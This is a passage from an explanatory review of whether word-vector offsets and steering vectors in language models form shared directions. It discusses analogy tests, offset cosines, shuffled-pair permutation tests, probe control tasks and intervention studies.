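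The 80% isn't comparable with accuracy on the standard test, because Feucht and colleagues looked for the answer only among the words in the same task. The currency task from the Google set has 30 countries, so there are at most about 60 candidates, instead of a vocabulary of many thousands. Half of these are countries, and an offset that leads only to currencies in general is enough to rule them out. The correct currency then only has to be the one closest to the country.

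In another respect, the test is harder than the standard one. Feucht and colleagues don't mention excluding the input words, and they report that wrong answers were often words from the question. This suggests that the query word could be returned as the answer, as in the unrestricted test. If so, closeness alone can't explain the correct answers, and the offset must have moved the result a substantial distance towards the target. But class separation could produce such an offset too, so this experiment also needs shuffled pairs.

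### One vector for many capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for an offset that the model adds during its computation. They gave GPT-2 Medium a question about the capital of Poland and compared the internal vector at each layer with the output vectors. The closest match was *Poland* before layer 19 and *Warsaw* after it. The layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, caused the change by adding a vector to the internal vector.

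Merullo and colleagues then tested whether this vector would work for other countries. They wrote meaningless repeating sequences, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which lead the model to predict *China* again. While the model processed the sequence, they replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with vectors from the Polish example. In this case, the prediction changed from *China* to *Beijing*. They did the same for capitalising words and putting verbs in the past tense:

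| Task | Target became the top word | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Lower case to upper case | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The candidates were all the tokens in the vocabulary, including the input word. When the vector had little or no effect, the input word usually still ranked first, much as the query word does in the unrestricted analogy test. The top-word percentages understate the vector's effect, since the average rank of the correct capital rose from about 10th to 3rd.

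The vector came from a single example and changed what the model predicted in new contexts, which is stronger evidence of a reusable direction than an analogy score is. For capitalisation, subtracting the vector also turned upper case into lower case, as we would expect if the two forms lie along one axis.

For capitals, it is less clear what the vector represents. In some failures, the model gave the wrong city, such as *Vienna* for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that many failures occur because the model only weakly associates less common countries with their capitals. If so, the vector may mainly turn a country into a city, while the model's existing association determines which city. Testing a vector from a question about another kind of city, such as a country's largest port, would help check this.

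Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as country and capital. They did not find it in the relations they tested where several words share an answer or a word has several answers. In the larger GPT-J model, the same procedure worked well for capitalisation but less well for capital cities and past tenses.

### When steering vectors work

Researchers also change a model's behaviour by adding directions, called steering vectors, to its internal vectors. One method, Contrastive Activation Addition, uses pairs of answers instead of pairs of words. For honesty, the prompt might be "Is the sky often blue?", with "Yes" as the honest answer and "No" as the dishonest one. Subtracting the internal vector at "No" from the one at "Yes" gives an offset for that prompt, and the average of these offsets over many prompts is the steering vector.

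Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this method on Llama-2-7B-chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. They estimated each steering vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. On average, steering made the intended answer more likely, but it made that answer less likely in about a third of cases, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. Tan and colleagues (2024) had already found that reliability depends heavily on the dataset.

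Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose individual offsets had a higher cosine with the steering vector, which is the average of those offsets. Including each offset in the average can't account for high cosines, because 250 unrelated offsets would each have a cosine of only about .06 with their average.

The result supports the idea that steering along a single direction works best when the pairs share that direction. But steering was also more reliable when the two classes of answer were better separated along the steering vector, and this separation correlated with agreement between the offsets. Two clusters with a wide gap between them would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that correct pairing makes steering reliable.

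Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that how the examples are paired affects the mean cosine but not the steering vector. Correct pairing may therefore make the mean cosine a better diagnostic without changing the steering. Two answers to the same prompt share most of their context, so subtracting one from the other shows more clearly whether the behaviour has the same direction in every prompt.

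Braun and colleagues also found that steering vectors from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosines above .99 with each other. By the averaging formula for independent pairs, samples of 250 examples would produce this agreement even if the offsets had a mean cosine of only .3. Getting nearly the same vector from new examples is therefore weak evidence of how well the direction fits a single case.

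Successful steering also does not identify a unique direction. Braun and colleagues estimated vectors for the same behaviours using seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. Cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from .07 to .86, but the vectors performed similarly overall. Some behaviours thus have several quite different directions that work about equally well, at least in this one model and on multiple-choice questions.

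More recent results also vary between sources of examples. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors for several kinds of cue in the prompt. On Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three cues had cosines of .49 to .82 with one another, but the vector for a fourth was unaligned with them. For one cue, the vectors from two question sets and a pooled set had cosines of .72 to .91 with one another, while the vector from another question set aligned with none of them. Some of the pooled vector's similarity may come from examples it shares with the others.

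The vectors in these comparisons came from different layers, and the unaligned question-set vector came from layer 3. Yao and colleagues caution that having the same number of entries doesn't make vectors from different parts of a model comparable, since their coordinates may not mean the same thing. When the 2026 study computed the average difference for each cue at one common middle layer of the same model, the mean cosine between these averages was .88. Some of the apparent disagreement between cues may therefore come from the choice of layer.

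## What should be shown before a shared direction is called an axis?

Closeness, class separation and word frequency can each make the pairs of a relation look as if they share a direction, and no single score rules out all three. A good case for an axis therefore needs several tests, each aimed at an explanation that the earlier ones have not ruled out. Most require only word vectors and a list of pairs, but the last requires a model whose behaviour we can change.

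### Accuracy beside searches that ignore the offset

A study that reports analogy accuracy should give four scores for the same questions: the standard score, the unrestricted score, and the scores of Linzen's two baselines, one that takes the nearest neighbour of b and one that searches near a* and b together. If the standard score is well above both baselines, closeness to the input words can't fully explain it. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* makes part of this comparison possible for newer embeddings, because it lists two methods that don't use offsets, SimilarToB and SimilarToAny, alongside methods that do.

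If a relation has 50 word pairs, its 2,450 analogy questions give us evidence from 50 pairs, not 2,450 separate observations. Each pair appears in 98 of the questions, so one badly fitted word vector can spoil many answers at once.

A large margin over the baselines could still come from class separation, because the step from an average country to an average capital also helps the search.

### Offset cosines beside random pairs

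Measuring offset concentration doesn't require searching for a nearest word, and comparing it with the concentration of random pairs shows whether the offsets are more parallel than those between unrelated words. The random pairs should match the real ones in word class and frequency difference. For *happy*:*happiness*, a matching pair would be an adjective and an unrelated noun that is rarer by the same factor.

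A significant result is not enough, because tiny effects easily become significant. With 50 random pairs in 300 dimensions, the concentration varies around zero with a standard deviation of only about .0017. A concentration of .01 would be six standard deviations above chance, yet the offsets would be more than 89 degrees apart on average, and a common direction would account for about 1% of their squared length. A p-value measures only how surprising a result would be if there were no effect, so a study should also report the concentration, which measures how large the effect is. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* gives both kinds of information in words when it describes the directions as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more parallel than those of wrongly matched pairs.

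The concentration also needs a margin of error. Fifty offsets yield 1,225 cosines, but these aren't independent, because each offset appears in 49 of them. Suppose the concentration is .295 and the offsets' cosines with their common direction have a standard deviation of .15. Treating the 1,225 cosines as independent would give a standard error of about .0035 and a 95% interval of .288–.302. The correct standard error is about .023, which gives an interval of .25–.34.

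To avoid this mistake, we resample pairs, not cosines:

1. Draw 50 pairs from the list at random, allowing the same pair to come up more than once.
2. Compute the concentration, leaving out any cosine between a pair and its own copy, which is always 1.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

If some pairs belong together, such as *she*:*he* and *her*:*his*, we should resample them as a group. Class separation could still explain an interval well above the random level.

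### Shuffled pairs and p-values

Shuffling the second words removes that explanation, since the two classes stay where they are and only the matching changes. Fournier and colleagues average their pairing consistency score over 50 shuffles, but they don't report p-values. A permutation test supplies one. We compute the concentration of the true pairs, then that of many shuffled lists, and count how often a shuffled list does at least as well:

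p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the true pairs) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The 1s are added because the true matching is one of the possible matchings. Each shuffle produces a full set of 1,225 cosines, so the comparison allows for the cosines' dependence on one another. Strictly, the shuffles should be drawn from all possible matchings, including those that keep some true pairs together. Fournier and colleagues exclude true pairs, but a random shuffle of 50 words keeps only one on average, so the difference should be small.

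With 50 shuffles, the lowest possible p is 1/51, or about .02, which occurs when the true pairs beat every shuffle. That is low enough to test one relation at the usual threshold of .05, but not to test all 40 BATS relations, which requires a stricter threshold. Testing each relation at .05 would produce about two false positives if no effect were real, and the chance of at least one would be 87% if the tests were independent.

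The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .05/40 = .00125. A relation needs at least 799 shuffles to reach this threshold, because the smallest possible p-value with 799 is 1/800 = .00125. With exactly 799 shuffles, the relation fails if even one matches or beats the true pairs. With 9,999 shuffles, it still passes if up to 11 do. Holm's method is slightly less strict because it compares the smallest p-value with .05/40, the next with .05/39, and so on until one fails.

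Such corrections can change a conclusion. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports steering a language model along a direction found by a probe. At one steering strength, both 95% intervals excluded zero, but after Holm's correction both p-values were .0549, above the study's own significance threshold.

If a relation passes, its offsets depend on correct matching. But correct pairs may score better than mismatched ones because of a looser association, like the one between *Canada* and *Toronto*, which is not its capital, or because countries with frequently used names tend to have capitals with frequently used names.

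### Held-out pairs and unrelated words

A direction should also work for pairs left out of its estimate. For capitals, we leave out Canada and Ottawa, average the other 49 offsets, and compute the cosine between this average and the offset from *Canada* to each of the 50 capitals. Then we record the rank of *Ottawa* and repeat this for the other countries. If the vectors contained no information about which capital belongs to which country, we would expect about one correct capital in 50 to rank first. The share of correct capitals that rank first is an effect size that readers can interpret without knowing about cosines.

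This rules out the explanation that the direction merely fits the pairs on the list, but the correct capital could still be chosen only because its vector is the closest to its country's. All 50 capitals are separated from *Canada* by roughly the same gap, so the capital with the shortest offset tends to have the highest cosine with the direction of that gap. The candidates should therefore include *Toronto*, *Montreal* and other cities closely associated with Canada. If *Toronto* is chosen as often as *Ottawa*, the vectors represent which cities are in a country but not which one is its capital.

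Random splits can also be too easy, because the held-out pairs may resemble the others in topic. A harder test estimates the direction from one family of words, such as European countries, and tries it on another, such as African countries. For plurals, BATS already provides two lists, one of regular plurals such as *student*:*students* and one with spelling changes such as *wife*:*wives*.

If two families of 25 pairs share one direction, the averaging formula gives an expected cosine between their average offsets of about .91 when the mean cosine among all the offsets is .295, and about .86 when it is .198. A much lower value would suggest that each family has its own direction, as weapons and dwellings do within the part–whole relation.

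### Control tasks for fitted directions

Researchers often find a direction by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a vector, instead of averaging offsets. A probe can succeed by memorising its training words. To measure how much it memorises, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, which the word kept wherever it occurred. Grammar can't help with such tags. They call the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random tags the probe's selectivity, and measured it on vectors from ELMo, a language model from 2018:

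| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the large one can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining models' internals, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes.

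*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind random-label controls, that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. It does so because its results conflicted. One probing method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The objection is fair, because each random tag is assigned to a particular word, so a vector that makes the word easy to identify also makes the tag easy to learn. Hewitt and Liang suggest something similar to explain why ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity.

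Shuffled pairs are the nearest equivalent for offsets. If we fit a direction to 50 pairs, we should fit another to the same words shuffled and test both on held-out true pairs. A plain average is less able to memorise the pairs, so it needs this control less. Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the offsets are parallel. Lee and colleagues list as separate claims that all pairs of a concept belong to a shared subspace and that a linear probe can measure the concept.

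### Pairs matched for frequency and word class

We can shuffle second words only within groups of similar pairs, so that frequency doesn't favour the true pairs. For example, we could sort 50 pairs by the frequency of the second word and divide them into ten groups of five. That still allows 120¹⁰ different matchings, far more than we need. If a relation includes several word classes, each group should also contain only one class.

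*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to probes that predict whether inserting an internal vector from a model's written reasoning will lead to success on the task. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in its main results still beat these shuffled-label controls, by an average of .284 in AUC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and .263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

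Matching rules out only the features we match. The vectors for rich countries might be closer to those for their capitals than the vectors for poor countries are to theirs, and we wouldn't necessarily see this in a list sorted by frequency.

### Other training runs and other coordinates

A result from one set of vectors may be specific to that set. Training the same method on the same text from several random starting points shows how much the scores vary by chance. We should compare scores between runs rather than directions, because two runs can produce the same arrangement of words, rotated differently. For a claim about word2vec in general, each run counts as one observation, so testing more word pairs in a single run is no substitute for more runs.

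The choice of coordinates also needs checking, because the same language model probabilities are compatible with different angles between output vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* notes that adding the same constant vector to every output vector leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. This doesn't affect offset cosines, because the constant cancels when we subtract one word's vector from another's. But it changes the cosines between words, and therefore the 3CosAdd score and the nearest-neighbour baselines.

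Stretching the space changes offset cosines, so a study can report the shuffled-pair comparison both in the original coordinates and with Park and colleagues' causal inner product. The transformation must be chosen without using the test pairs, because one chosen after seeing them could make their offsets parallel. A result is more credible if it holds under two reasonable choices, but it could still fail under others.

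### Changing the vector in a model

The tests above measure where vectors lie. In a language model, we can also test the proposed direction by moving an internal vector along it and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Moving along a plural direction should make *dogs* more likely relative to *dog*, and moving the other way should make it less likely. Both effects should also appear for nouns we didn't use to find the direction. Unrelated choices, such as whether the output is in English or French, should stay the same. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* calls this last requirement causal selectivity.

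*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) combines several of these precautions in a study of how models represent whether an answer is correct. It fits a direction on 200 questions and tests it on 617 others. Going from strong negative to strong positive steering changed the outcome by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for a perpendicular one. Steering had a specific effect of at least four points in all six models tested.

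One random direction is a weak control, though. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the random direction shifted the measured outcome by −6.6 points at one strength and −7.8 at a higher one. The probe's direction still had much larger effects, between 18 and 34 points. If each direction counts as one observation, the proposed direction must have a larger effect than at least 19 random ones to reach p = 1/20.

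Testing a specific rival explanation also helps. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) examines a vector that makes a model write more analogies. Random vectors of the same length left one score at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. Subtracting the vector made analogies worse. The vector might only have made the text plainer, so the study applied it to creative writing, where outputs became longer and contained more analogies.

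*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) adds a test of whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour. The test removes only the part of the internal vector that lies along the direction. If the behaviour persists, the model has another way to produce it.

A direction can pass the earlier tests and still fail the steering test. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies models that receive conflicting instructions. The difference between the class averages separated the two classes best, but steering with it produced genuine compliance with the system's instruction at a rate of only .156, along with refusals and repetition. Steering with an average of probes trained on separate constraints reached .530. This result is relevant to word pairs because their average offset is also a difference between class averages. Even successful steering doesn't show whether it matters which words are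 paired.

### Plurals and capitals put through the tests

The table lists published results for plurals and for country-capital pairs. An asterisk marks an average over all ten BATS relations of that type, and "none known" marks a step with no known published result.

| Test | Plurals | Countries and capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline → 3CosAdd (Finley and colleagues) | .711 → .841 | .200 → .950 |
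| Unrestricted accuracy (GloVe) | 22.4%* | 12.2%* |
| Concentration, true and random pairs (word2vec) | .295* and .000 | .198* and .000 |
| Concentration of shuffled pairs (word2vec) | .111* | .170* |
| Pairing consistency (word2vec) | .851* | .559* |
| p-value from shuffled pairs | none known | none known |
| Held-out pairs against random pairs (LLaMA-2) | passed | passed |
| Held-out pairs against wrong partners | none known | none known |
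| Unrelated word families | none known | none known |
| Matched frequency and word class | none known | none known |
| Repeated training runs | none known | none known |
| Changed coordinates (Llama-2-7b) | works in two transformed spaces | 47% → 80% in one |
| Changing the model's vector | none known | right capital ranked first in 21.3% of cases (GPT-2 Medium) |

Whether capitals or plurals do better depends on the test. Capitals look far better on analogy questions, where adding the offset improves on the baseline much more for them than for plurals. But when we compare true pairs with shuffled ones, inflectional relations such as plurals do far better than encyclopedic ones such as capitals. A reader who saw only the analogy scores would probably pick capitals as the clearer case of a shared direction.

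However, these averages may differ greatly from the scores for plurals and capitals alone. Plurals make up two of the ten inflectional relations, and six of the others are about verbs. Capitals are one of ten encyclopedic relations, which also include animal sounds and the colours of things. Capitals could have a pairing consistency of .90 and the encyclopedic average would still be .559 if the other nine relations averaged .521. Fournier and colleagues made their code public, so someone could compute the score for each relation.

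For language models, the results on changed coordinates are encouraging but incomplete, because they lack a comparison with shuffled pairs. Feucht and colleagues found that arithmetic on noun plurals works both in the space built from attention heads that copy meanings and in the space built from heads that copy exact tokens. Arithmetic on plural verbs works only in the second space, perhaps because verb plurals have more to do with grammatical agreement than with meaning. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers after it had seen five worked examples.

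Of the two relations, only country–capital has a known intervention, but the vector that Merullo and colleagues used may represent only a general shift towards cities.

### Keep the analogy test, replace it, or give up on offsets?

Critics of the analogy test disagree about whether to keep using it. Linzen would let researchers use it alongside his baselines, but he also says they should consider replacing it with methods less sensitive to a word's neighbours. His position is therefore closer to that of Fournier and colleagues than is usually suggested. Fournier and colleagues want researchers to abandon the test and the training methods based on it. They would measure pairing consistency directly and use offset concentration as supplementary information.

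For claims about directions, Fournier and colleagues have the better argument. Baselines estimate how many correct answers closeness alone can produce, but no baseline for the analogy test separates true pairing from class separation. Pairing consistency isn't sufficient evidence of an axis either, since it depends on the coordinates and gives little information about the size of the effect. The analogy test remains reasonable for measuring how well a method retrieves words.

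Rogers and colleagues object more fundamentally that relations between words may not be regular enough for one offset to represent them. People rate *settlement* as more clearly built from a stem and a suffix than *government*, although both end in *-ment*. They might complete "trout is to river as lion is to" with *den*, *savanna* or *zoo*. Every word also takes part in many relations, and no space can keep all related words close together. Rogers and colleagues would prefer methods that identify relations between words at any distance in the space and rest on a more realistic account of meaning.

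The evidence from inflectional relations fits both views, because the regularity is real but most of each offset's squared length is specific to its pair. Fournier and colleagues compare the offsets with those of shuffled pairs, while Rogers and colleagues ask whether an offset leads to the right word. Ranking held-out words against close alternatives such as *Toronto* would serve both purposes, because it measures how often a direction learned from some pairs leads to the correct partner in others.
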